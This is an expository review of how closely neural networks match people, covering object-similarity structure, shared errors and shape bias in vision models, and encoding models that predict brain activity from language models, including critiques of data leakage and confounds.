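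Other work also finds that language models are weaker on what people know through the senses. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words. Models can still capture a good deal about colour. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences* (2023) found that the similarities between colours had a corresponding structure in people and in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model could represent red as closer to orange than to blue and still not use the colour of a fire engine when comparing it with an apple.

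A model's answers and its activations can also differ in how closely they match human similarity judgments. Du and colleagues tested both in two smaller open models, using 48 objects. For Qwen2-VL, which handles images and text, similarities based on its answers correlated with human ones at 0.70, but those based on its activations correlated at only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, a text-only model, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. The gap for Qwen2-VL is hard to interpret because the activations came from the part of the model that processes images, while the answers also drew on the part that processes language. It still means that scores for answers and activations are not interchangeable, even when both come from the odd-one-out task.

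### Matching objects without labels

RSA assumes that the network's representation of a dog corresponds to the human one. If someone removed the labels from the network's dissimilarity matrix and shuffled its rows and columns, could anyone identify the dog's row from the distances alone?

That is the test in Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*. They used Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, a method that searches for the matching between two sets of objects that best preserves the distances within each set. It minimises:

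cost = Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

D holds the human dissimilarities and D′ the network's. Γᵢₖ is how strongly the method matches object i in the human data to object k in the network's, and the sum runs over every combination of i, j, k and l. Matching i to k and j to l adds little to the sum only when i and j are about as far apart for people as k and l are for the network. The score is the percentage of objects matched to themselves.

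The texture-only network from the RSA discussion shows why this is stricter. That network gave dog-cat and car-truck a dissimilarity of 1 and every other pair 2. Its correlation with the human matrix was 0.83, entirely because of the split between animals and vehicles. Without labels, its dog and cat are interchangeable, as are its car and truck, and the animal pair can be swapped with the vehicle pair. Eight of the 24 possible matchings therefore fit equally well, and choosing among those eight at random gets one object in four right on average, the same as guessing among all 24.

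Takahashi and colleagues compared human data for all 1,854 THINGS objects with 27 networks. RSA showed little difference between the kinds of training. Classifiers and most self-supervised networks correlated with people at about 0.4, and CLIP models at about 0.5. Matching objects without labels showed much larger differences. Several CLIP models matched about 20% of objects correctly, and one reached 26%, where chance is about 0.05%. That model's wrong matches tended to be similar in meaning to the correct ones. Some classifiers matched about 10% correctly, and none of the self-supervised networks did better than chance.

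Clustering the activations of the self-supervised networks still produced groups that resembled human categories about as well as groups from ordinary classifiers did, at least when the networks had learned to tell pictures apart. The clusters could separate animals from vehicles, but the distances between activations were not human-like enough to identify which cluster was which.

Failing this test is weaker evidence than passing it, because the method can get stuck on a poor matching. Takahashi and colleagues therefore ran it 500 times per network and reported the solution with the lowest objective value. In those solutions, many classifiers and some CLIP models also scored at chance. When the researchers instead picked the solution with the most correct matches, most of the networks trained with labels or captions reached about 10%, while the best self-supervised one reached 1.5%. But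 picking solutions this way requires knowing the correct matches, which makes the test less strict.

They attribute the difference to language, counting category labels as a form of it. That seems plausible, though they acknowledge they could not control for training data or architecture. Dataset size does not seem to explain the differences among CLIP models, since the three best had not trained on the largest datasets. The human task may also favour networks trained with language, because it encourages people to judge by meaning more than by appearance.

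The test still compares only distances, so RSA's confounds could in principle affect it too. But a network is much less likely to pass by accident with 1,854 objects than with four.

### From similarity to inference

None of the THINGS studies tested whether networks reason with concepts as people do. An indirect test is whether a system's concepts stay the same from task to task, as they should if the system draws on one body of knowledge for all of them. *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans and LLMs* estimated the structure of concepts with three techniques from cognitive psychology. In people, the structure was much the same whatever the technique, language or culture. In a language model, the structure from any one task was fairly close to the human one, but it varied much more between tasks than it did in people. A good score on the odd-one-out task is therefore weak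 evidence about how a language model will use the same concepts in other tasks.

| Study | Same groupings | Same dimensions | Same use in inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muttenthaler and colleagues | Partial support, strongest for caption-trained models after the transformation | Many human dimensions recoverable, with different weights | Not tested |
| Mahner and colleagues | Moderate support | Partial support, but the network relies more on appearance | Not tested |
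| Du and colleagues | Strong support for broad categories | Partial support, with some colour dimensions missing | Not tested |
| Takahashi and colleagues | Support down to individual objects for some CLIP models | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories in humans and LLMs* | Fair support on any one task | Not tested | Indirect evidence against |

THINGS contains only concrete objects, so a network could match people on every one of them and still differ from them on abstract concepts such as fairness or harm.

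## Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

Suppose Ana and Ben each recognise the objects in 80 of 100 degraded photographs. Ana fails on the blurred ones and Ben on the ones with strange colours. They have the same accuracy, but they evidently rely on different things in the pictures. If they had failed on the same 20 photographs, it would be more plausible that they recognise objects in the same way.

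Researchers can compare a network with a person in the same way. They need pictures on which both make mistakes, but both make very few on ordinary photographs. Most studies therefore use an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, with images such as sketches, silhouettes or noisy photographs that are unlike those in the network's training set.

### Counting shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency, which is how far two observers are right and wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. They calculate it with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to check whether two raters agree. In this example, a person and a model classify the same 100 images:

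| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 62 | 18 | 80 |
| Person wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They are both right or both wrong on 74 images, so the observed agreement is 0.74. But two observers with these accuracies would often agree even if their errors had nothing to do with each other. They would both be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so the expected agreement is 0.62. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they cover:

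κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.32

A kappa of 0 means that they share no more errors than chance would produce, and a negative kappa means that their errors tend to fall on different images. A kappa of 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same images, which is impossible here because the model makes ten more mistakes than the person. The highest kappa this pair could reach is 0.74, with agreement of 0.90, if the model failed on all 20 images that the person got wrong. The maximum kappa falls as the gap in accuracy grows. If one observer is always right, kappa is 0 regardless of the other's answers.

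*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more intuitive meaning. In its interpretation, the model copies the person's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of the images, and its results on the rest are independent of the person's. If the two have equal accuracy, kappa is the fraction copied. If they don't, kappa is that fraction multiplied by a correction that depends on both accuracies and on who copies whom. In the example, the model would have to copy 37.5% of the person's results to reach a kappa of 0.32, while the person would have to copy 28.6% of the model's.

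The correction disappears when people get exactly half the images right, so Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images of about that difficulty. The score is still capped, however, and a model that is right 90% of the time on such images cannot score above 0.20.

Kappa also does not measure whether the wrong answers match. If a person calls a blurred dog a cat and the model calls it a truck, that counts as agreement because both are wrong.

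### What the first comparisons found

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues used data from ten people who saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. They compared these answers with those of 16 convolutional networks, which build their representation of an image from small local patterns. They also tested CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections whose developers had called it the best current model of the part of the primate brain that recognises objects.

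Each picture in one set of 1,280 combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. The average kappa on these pictures was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network. CORnet-S predicted brain activity well, but its average kappa with people was only 0.066. AlexNet, which dates from 2012, was slightly higher than both networks at 0.080. CORnet-S made mistakes much more like ResNet-50's than like people's, with a kappa of 0.711 between the two networks.

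The networks agreed with one another more than people did on all three kinds of altered image. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or on pictures with conflicting shape and texture.

Geirhos and colleagues argue that making the same errors is necessary for two systems to share a strategy, but not sufficient. Two sorting algorithms, for example, can take different steps and still always produce the same sequence. Low error consistency is therefore more informative than high error consistency. But error consistency between people was only 0.331, although they presumably recognise objects in much the same way. As with other noisy human data, the human score is a better standard for a network than 1.

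A year later, a much larger study, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 out-of-distribution datasets, using 85,120 human responses. Five of the datasets consisted of sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, photographs in the style of paintings, and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The other twelve used distortions such as noise, blur and rotation, most of them at several strengths. A burst of visual noise followed each picture to limit further processing in the brain, so the results describe what people recognise at a glance. Researchers still use this benchmark, called model-vs-human.

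The best models were as accurate as people or better on most of the datasets, but they still made different errors from people. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million images, was right 83% of the time, more than any other model. It also had the highest raw agreement with people, at 0.764, mainly because both were usually right. Its error consistency, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was only 0.169, about the same as AlexNet's 0.165. CLIP, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, had the highest error consistency, at 0.281.

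These averages combine two different patterns. On sketches, line drawings, silhouettes, blurred images, and pictures with conflicting shape and texture, more accurate models made more human-like errors. On sketches, a few models trained on a lot of data agreed with people more than they agreed with standard networks. On the other twelve datasets, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors, and the gap between people and models stayed large.

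Training data had the clearest effect. In a regression across the 52 models, those trained on more than the usual 1.3 million ImageNet pictures had significantly higher error consistency with people. Vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer, had a smaller advantage over convolutional networks. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts, whatever their architecture. On line drawings, ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.68 with VGG-16, a different architecture trained on the same pictures. Its kappa with another ResNet-50, trained on pictures whose textures had been replaced, was only 0.10. But on silhouettes the two kappas were nearly equal, at 0.71 and 0.67.

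The amount of data does not explain CLIP's result, since Noisy Student had nearly as much and scored far lower. To test whether better labels explained it, the researchers had CLIP relabel ImageNet and trained a ResNet-50 on the new labels, which barely helped. A version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 also did poorly, so CLIP's way of learning was not enough alone. Its success seems to depend on combining that way of learning with a transformer.

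### Shape and texture

Pictures with conflicting cues also give a second measure, shape bias. If a picture has the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant, "cat" counts as a shape decision and "elephant" as a texture decision. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) gives the formula:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

People average 96% on shape bias, and a standard ResNet-50 scores 21%. Evidence is mixed on whether networks that rely more on shape also make more human-like mistakes.

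In adversarial training, a network learns from images with small changes designed to fool it. In one 2021 study, ResNet-50s with stronger adversarial training had a greater shape bias. Their error consistency with people also rose, from 0.178 to 0.240, while their accuracy on out-of-distribution images fell. But *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) found that when a ResNet was fine-tuned on altered images, its shape bias rose and its errors became less like people's.

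Shape bias has several weaknesses as a measure. It leaves out every picture that the model assigns to neither the shape category nor the texture category, so a model could score highly by getting a few shapes right and assigning the rest to unrelated categories. Some textures also carry traces of the shape of the object they were taken from, as examples in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* show, so a model that chooses the texture category may be responding to shape.

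To classify an image with CLIP, researchers compare it with a short text for each category, and the wording of these texts also affects the results. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023) reports that CLIP's shape bias was 80% with one wording and 57% when the researchers averaged over 80 wordings. Its error consistency hardly changed, going from 0.26 to 0.28.

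Adding a large language model does not reliably increase shape bias. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images and found no clear relationship between shape bias and the size of the language model. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's leading model for images, had one of the lowest scores.

### Larger models and generative classifiers

*Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported that Google's ViT-22B came closer than any earlier model to people's preference for shape over texture.

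Jaini and colleagues then used image generators as classifiers. Imagen and Stable Diffusion generate pictures from text by gradually removing noise. The researchers added noise to each test image and had the model restore it 16 times, once for each category, with a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". They took the category whose restored image was closest to the original as the model's answer. They used a third generator, Parti, in a similar way, except that it can calculate directly how probable the image is under each prompt.

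The table gives their results on the model-vs-human benchmark.

| Model | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| CLIP, 80 wordings | 57% | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |

ViT-22B had a much higher shape bias than CLIP and was more accurate, but its errors were no closer to people's. Imagen's 0.31 was the best score so far. The result interested vision scientists because of a theory, dating to Hermann von Helmholtz in the 1860s, that people see by inferring what could have caused the image on the retina. A brain that works this way needs something like a generative model. If generative training made Imagen's errors more human-like, that would be some evidence for the theory.

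A simpler explanation is that Imagen's classifier shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, while most of the other models receive 224 × 224. Shrinking removes fine detail, much as blurring does. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested this on a large CLIP model with no generative training and an error consistency of 0.28. Shrinking the test images to Imagen's resolution and enlarging them again raised the score to 0.35. A moderate blur raised it to 0.37, well above Imagen's score, but blurring the images too much lowered it again.

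The earlier results fit this explanation. Jaini and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion and Parti larger images than Imagen, and neither had higher error consistency than CLIP. Resizing does not explain everything, though, because both still had a shape bias above 90%. Jaini and colleagues noticed that the images the generators restored contained little texture, so denoising may itself favour shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) trained models at different points between the two kinds of objective and argues that the most human-like ones are somewhere in the middle. However, it used only two training runs for each setting.

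Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because human vision loses fine detail too, first in the optics of the eye and then in early visual processing, especially when a picture appears for only 200 milliseconds. The blur that gave the highest error consistency was close to the one that best matched measurements of human sensitivity to detail. But they chose the blur strength using the benchmark itself, so 0.37 may be slightly too high. Blur may also help by bringing a very accurate model closer to human accuracy, which raises the maximum possible kappa.

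The experiment also complicates the claim that systems with the same strategy must make the same errors. The network's weights stayed the same, and its errors became more human-like only because it received different images. A low kappa can therefore mean that two systems process the same information differently or that they receive different information.

### Which differences are reliable

Researchers used to report error consistency without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimate one by bootstrapping. They randomly draw images from the original set, allowing repeats, until they have a new set of the same size, then recalculate kappa. They repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval.

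In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 images, which is roughly the whole difference between people and machines in the 2021 study. The interval is wide because kappa depends heavily on the images that at least one observer gets wrong, and there may be few of them. The estimate also tends to be too low when there are few images and accuracy is very high or very low.

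The main finding of the 2021 study, that people agree with each other more than any of the 52 models agrees with them, still holds because it averages over many people and datasets. The ranking of the models is less certain. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the original ranking and the bootstrapped ones was 0.88, so about 94% of pairs of models kept their order. The pairs that changed places tended to be close together, and every model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours. In another benchmark, Brain-Score, a version of CLIP was clearly first on error consistency, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second. Imagen's lead of 0.03 over CLIP may therefore be noise.

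Klein and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 images per observer and aiming for about 75% accuracy, and never more than 90%. An accuracy of 50% would remove the correction for unequal accuracy, but they compromise on an easier task, partly because people lose motivation when a task is too hard.

### Comparing distortions by how hard they are for people

The 2021 benchmark gives every dataset equal weight, although some distortions make images much harder to recognise than others. Rotation and blur, for example, have no common unit. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the benchmark in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, placing its distortions on a single scale based on how much each one reduces human accuracy.

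They first convert accuracy to a logit, the logarithm of the odds of being right. This stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The score for a distortion is then:

OOD score = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without) / standard deviation without

Suppose people are right on 95% of undistorted pictures and 75% of blurred ones. The logits of these accuracies are 2.94 and 1.10. If the standard deviation for undistorted pictures is 0.5, the blur's score is (1.10 − 2.94) / 0.5 = −3.7. Any other distortion with the same score is equally hard for people, even if it looks very different.

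A statistical model sorted the distortions into four groups. The "reference" group contains pictures about as easy as undistorted ones. "Near-OOD" pictures are moderately harder, "far-OOD" pictures are much harder, and on "extreme-OOD" pictures people do no better than chance. Xu and colleagues leave this last group out when they compare models, because errors on unrecognisable pictures are just guesses.

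Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers who were both wrong gave the same wrong answer, which kappa ignores. The two measures can differ greatly. With very low contrast, people strongly agreed on which pictures were hard but rarely gave the same wrong label. To rank the models, Xu and colleagues averaged agreement on wrong answers with error consistency and divided the result by the human score for the same distortion.

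The ranking depended on difficulty:

- On near-OOD pictures, convolutional networks and models trained on both images and text were more human-like than vision transformers.
- On far-OOD pictures, vision transformers and the image-text models were more human-like than convolutional networks.

The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its abstract, results and discussion all give the order used here. The image-text models, mostly versions of CLIP, were the only kind that did well in both groups. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

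Xu and colleagues offer one explanation that resembles the texture problem in RSA. Under mild distortion, shape and texture usually still go together, so a network that relies on texture can fail on many of the same pictures as people. Heavy blur or noise destroys the texture, and under those conditions the convolutional networks' error consistency with people dropped almost to zero. A network's score on mild distortions is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle severe ones.

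The comparison between architectures is rough. Xu and colleagues group EfficientNet, a convolutional network, with the transformers. The models also differ in their training data, and the researchers say they cannot tell how much of the pattern comes from architecture rather than training. In addition, only four people saw each distortion.

### Multimodal models in 2026

Xu and colleagues tested models such as CLIP, which are much weaker than current multimodal systems. The best evidence on error consistency in newer models comes from *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026), which compared 45 models with the original ten observers on 80 silhouettes from the earlier experiments. Fifteen of the models were image encoders and 30 were multimodal models that answer in text, including 23 closed commercial ones.

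Thirty-four models were more accurate than people. Only four of those also matched the error consistency between people, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score. The other 30 had a median error consistency of 78% of the human level, though several were as accurate as those four. Among the open multimodal models, the most human-like was LLaVA-1.5-7B, which never reached human accuracy.

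The four leading models' errors on silhouettes no longer rule out a humanlike strategy, though a high kappa cannot establish more than that. The estimates are also imprecise because there are only 80 images. If the interval is 0.2 wide with 400 images, it should be about 0.45 wide with 80, although averaging over ten people reduces the noise somewhat. Athreya and Malladi therefore describe the result as parity with people, and their interval for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the human level.

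The 30 lower scores are also hard to interpret. Athreya and Malladi argue that the models' high accuracy does not explain these scores, because kappa corrects for chance agreement. That seems too strong, since a difference in accuracy still caps kappa. In the 2020 study, people were right on about 75% of silhouettes. A model that is right on 95% could have a kappa of at most 0.27 with them, even if people also got wrong every picture it got wrong. Some of these models may score below the human level simply because they are better at the task.

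Silhouettes are also a favourable test, because they were one of the five datasets on which more accurate models already made more human-like errors by 2021. Athreya and Malladi did not measure error consistency on the kinds of distortion where the gap had stayed large. Their other tasks, which tested how models group colours and objects, produced different rankings, with correlations between tasks ranging from 0.15 to 0.62, so a model that groups colours as people do might not be especially human-like at recognising shapes.

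Errors in describing whole scenes give a rougher comparison. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) looked for errors, such as missing or inventing an object, in a decade of models that describe images. In recent multimodal models, only one type of error remained significant, and it suggests that the models sometimes base their descriptions on different parts of the image than people do.

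## Predicting brain activity from language models

People and networks can make the same mistakes for different reasons, so researchers also compare what happens inside them. For language, most use an encoding model, a regression that predicts a person's brain activity from a network's activations for the same text. The brain score is how well the regression predicts responses to text that wasn't used to fit it.

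### How an encoding model works

With fMRI scans of people reading sentences, the usual steps are:

1. Record the response of each voxel to each sentence. Many studies keep only voxels in the language network, a set of frontal and temporal areas, mainly on the left, that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of made-up words.
2. Give the same sentences to a language model and record the activations of one layer. To get a single vector for the sentence, researchers take the last word's vector or add up the vectors for all the words.
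3. Using some of the sentences, find the weighted combination of activations that best reproduces each voxel's responses.
4. Apply those weights to the remaining sentences and correlate the predicted responses with the real ones.
5. Divide by the noise ceiling, then average over voxels and people.
6. Repeat for every layer and report the best one.

In step 3, there are often more weights than sentences. Each layer of GPT2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 1,600 units, while one widely used experiment has only 243 sentences. To reduce chance fits, researchers often use ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It minimises:

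Σ(y − ŷ)² + λΣw²

Here y is the voxel's response to a sentence, ŷ is the predicted response, w is a weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose one unit has activations of −1, 0 and 1 for three sentences, and the voxel's responses are −3, 1 and 2. The best weight is 2.5 with no penalty but only 1 with λ = 3, so the penalty makes the predictions less extreme. Researchers choose λ by trying several values on data they keep separate from the final test.

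### The case for next-word prediction

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, scored 43 language models against three sets of brain recordings. The simplest models, such as GloVe, give each word one fixed vector whatever the context. The most complex were transformers such as GPT2-XL, whose vector for a word also depends on the words before it. GPT2-XL had the best results overall:

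| Recordings | Task | Noise ceiling | GPT2-XL's score as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira (fMRI) | Reading short passages, one sentence at a time | 0.32 | Close to 100% |
| Fedorenko (ECoG) | Reading separate sentences, one word at a time | 0.17 | Close to 100% |
| Blank (fMRI) | Listening to stories of about five minutes | 0.20 | 32% |

Earlier models had typically explained at most 30% to 50% of the predictable signal. But the ceilings were low. A correlation of 0.32 corresponds to about 10% of the variance in the recordings, and 0.17 to about 3%. If the ceilings are right, a score near 100% means that GPT2-XL explained nearly all of the consistent signal, which was a small share of the recorded activity.

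To find out what made some models score higher, Schrimpf and colleagues tested the models on several language tasks. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to have higher brain scores (r = 0.44), and no other task showed this relationship. The researchers concluded that the brain's language system is also optimised for prediction, as a way of extracting meaning.

The correlation between how well models predict words and how well they fit brain data is modest, accounting for about a fifth of the variation between models. Models that predict words well also tend to differ from the rest in other ways, including size, and *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that bigger models usually fit brain data better. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (2024) suggests that learning to predict words may be a good way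 to discover useful features of language, and that those features could fit brain data whether or not the brain itself predicts words.

Schrimpf and colleagues also scored untrained models, whose weights were random. These models scored well above chance, and their scores correlated with those of the trained versions. This suggested that the architecture itself makes a model more brain-like.

### Choosing sentences to drive or suppress the brain

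If an encoding model has learned something general about the brain, researchers should be able to use it to find new sentences that have a particular effect on new people. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*. They scanned five people reading 1,000 varied six-word sentences, then averaged the responses across the left-hemisphere language network and across people to get one number per sentence. An encoding model built on layer 22 of GPT2-XL predicted this number for held-out sentences with a correlation of 0.38, against a ceiling of 0.56.

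They then used the encoding model to search about 1.8 million sentences from nine collections of text. They selected the 250 sentences with the highest predicted responses ("drive" sentences) and the 250 with the lowest ("suppress" sentences). "Turin loves me not, nor will" was a drive sentence, and "We were sitting on the couch" was a suppress sentence.

Three new people read the selected sentences mixed in with the original 1,000. On average, their language networks responded 85.7% more strongly to drive sentences than to the original ones, and 97.5% less strongly to suppress sentences. When four other people read the sentences in blocks of one type, the differences were smaller, at 12.9% for drive sentences and 56.6% for suppress sentences.

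Tuckute and colleagues also rewrote random sentences step by step to raise or lower the predicted response. In two people, the sentences rewritten to drive the network raised its response by 57%, but those rewritten to suppress it did not lower it. The rewritten sentences often resembled lists of words, and the encoding model had not been fitted to any such text. Its predictions are therefore more trustworthy for ordinary text than for text that an algorithm has altered to make the predicted response extreme.

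For single sentences from the original 1,000, the predictions correlated with the new participants' responses at 0.30. Tuckute and colleagues estimated that a perfect model would reach 0.39.

This is probably the strongest evidence that language models can predict brain activity, but a fairly simple property, how unusual the sentences were, may explain much of it. The language network responded more strongly to sentences to which GPT2-XL assigned a low probability, with a correlation of −0.30 between response and log probability across the original sentences. The response correlated more strongly, at −0.41, with people's ratings of how common a sentence seemed. Searching for unusual sentences without an encoding model might therefore have found many of the same drive sentences.

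The encoding model also predicted only one number per sentence, the strength of the whole language network's response. Its success shows that GPT2-XL's activations contain information about the strength of that response, but not that GPT2-XL represents the sentence's meaning as the brain does. Nor does it show that the success depends on training a model to predict the next word, because an encoding model built on BERT-large, which learns by filling in missing words, also predicted the responses well.

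### How shuffling leaks information

*What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the three sets of recordings from the 2021 study, concentrating on the Pereira recordings. These come from two experiments. Nine people read 384 sentences in one, and six read 243 in the other. The sentences formed passages of three or four, with one brain scan after each sentence.

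The 2021 study shuffled the sentences before dividing them into training and test sets, so a test sentence could come from the same passage as several training sentences. This is a problem because brain activity at one moment resembles activity shortly afterwards, partly for reasons unrelated to the text. For example, a reader may be unusually alert throughout one passage.

To measure the effect, Feghhi and colleagues built a set of features called OASM, which records only which sentences are close together in the same passage. With two passages of three sentences each, the features would look roughly like this:

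| Sentence | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 | Feature 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| B2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |

Suppose a voxel responds strongly throughout passage A because the reader is alert. If A1 and A3 are in the training set, the regression gives positive weights to the first three features. It then correctly predicts a strong response to A2 without using any information about the words. If all of passage A is in the test set, the first three features are zero for every training sentence, so the regression cannot learn their weights and can only predict an average response.

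GPT2-XL can benefit from the same leak. Its activations are more similar within a passage than between passages, because it processes each sentence together with the earlier ones in the passage and the sentences share a topic.

With shuffled sentences, OASM predicted brain activity better than GPT2-XL in both experiments. Feghhi and colleagues then calculated how much of GPT2-XL's success OASM could account for. For example, if GPT2-XL explained 10% of the variance alone, OASM explained 12%, and the two together explained 14%, GPT2-XL would add only 2 points to OASM. OASM would therefore account for the other 8 of GPT2-XL's 10 points, or 80%. The actual figures were 81.5% in the 384-sentence experiment and 62.7% in the 243-sentence experiment.

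Feghhi and colleagues acknowledge that some of this overlap could be legitimate, because sentences in the same passage are also related in meaning. But a shuffled test cannot separate similarity in meaning from the effects of alertness or anything else that lasts for a whole passage.

Shuffling also changed which layers looked most brain-like. The early and late layers of GPT2-XL scored highest with shuffled sentences, but the middle layers scored highest when Feghhi and colleagues kept each passage together. The two sets of layer scores were negatively correlated, at −0.93 in one experiment and −0.76 in the other. A study that used shuffled data to choose a layer could therefore have chosen one that scores among the lowest when passages are kept together.

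### Why untrained models scored well

Keeping passages together removes the leak, but untrained models still score above chance. Feghhi and colleagues found that this is explained by two simple features, the number of words in a sentence and its position (first to fourth) in the passage. These accounted for 98.4% of what untrained GPT2-XL explained in the 384-sentence experiment and 100% in the 243-sentence experiment. After correction for the number of tests, adding the untrained model to the two features did not significantly improve the prediction for any voxel.

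A network with random weights can encode both sentence length and a sentence's position in a passage. The activation function in GPT2-XL turns inputs that average zero into outputs that average slightly more than zero. When researchers add up the vectors for the words in a sentence, these small positive values accumulate, so the total reflects the number of words. GPT2-XL also adds a vector to each word according to its position in the text. Even when these position vectors are random, they are the same for every passage, so the representations of first sentences have something in common.

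This undermines the argument that the transformer architecture makes computations more brain-like. The architecture contributes to the score only by passing on length and position. In the 384-sentence experiment, the best layer in six of ten untrained copies was the input layer, which comes before the transformer's processing.

### What training adds

Trained GPT2-XL does contain more than length and position. With passages kept together, it explained 3.2% and 3.7% of the raw variance in the two experiments. Feghhi and colleagues added progressively more complex features to see how much of this they could account for:

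| Features | 384-sentence experiment | 243-sentence experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Plus one fixed vector for each word | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Plus separate vectors for a word's different senses | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Plus sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

Fixed word vectors produced the biggest gain after sentence length and position. Unlike sentence length, these vectors carry information about meaning, so this part of the match between GPT2-XL and the brain does concern language, but it does not require a model that processes words in context. GloVe vectors, combined with length and position, accounted for 85.4% and 90.1% of what GPT2-XL explained. The results were similar for RoBERTa-Large, which is trained to fill in missing words.

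The other two sets of recordings gave even less support to the original interpretation. In the ECoG data, a feature that tracks only a word's position in its sentence accounted for everything that untrained GPT2-XL explained and 81.6% of what the trained version did. Position may reflect a real part of language processing, since activity in these recordings rises over the course of a sentence, possibly because people are building up its meaning. In the story-listening data, GPT2-XL did no better than chance once Feghhi and colleagues held out whole stories.

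Context may still matter despite these results, because the recordings are noisy and cover few sentences, which makes small contributions hard to detect. Feghhi and colleagues note that complex features may have a larger advantage in datasets with much more data per person, but they did not test such datasets.

A larger follow-up, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025), covers many models and methods. It finds that position and word rate (the number of words in a given time) predict brain activity about as well as trained language models do, and that such confounds fully account for the success of untrained models. It also finds that the way researchers extract activations, such as taking the last vector or summing them all, can make some kinds of model appear more brain-like than others.

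*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) proposes a stricter standard, L-PACT, under which a model must pass several tests at once, including predicting brain activity better than demanding controls and reproducing patterns found between brains. Of 414 prediction results, 196 beat a basic set of nuisance features, but none also beat the stricter controls, such as the model's own activations shifted in time. None of the 146 combined results passed overall. A signal that Jia planted in simulated data did pass, so a positive result is possible. But the paper is a single-author preprint, and each comparison uses few independent recordings. In one of its three main datasets, even comparisons between human brains failed the test of shared patterns. The paper is therefore better evidence for using strict controls than against alignment.

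### What survives

The experiment by Tuckute and colleagues avoids the main problems with the Pereira recordings. The encoding model was trained on separate sentences of equal length, so position in a passage and sentence length could not have helped it. It also successfully predicted brain responses to new sentences in new people, which leakage between neighbouring scans cannot explain.

The match also seems to depend on training with human language. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) compared 19 transformers trained on text with three trained on protein data. The protein models had a similar architecture and learned by filling in missing items, as BERT does. Their alignment with the brain vanished, which suggests that training a transformer on just any data is not enough to predict brain activity.

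It is less clear which aspect of language training matters. Parra used the 243-sentence Pereira experiment and apparently let sentences from the same passage appear in both the training and test data. This could have helped the text models, because their activations are similar for sentences on the same topic. A protein model that cannot recognise the topic of an English sentence would not have had that advantage, which may explain part of the difference between the two kinds of model.

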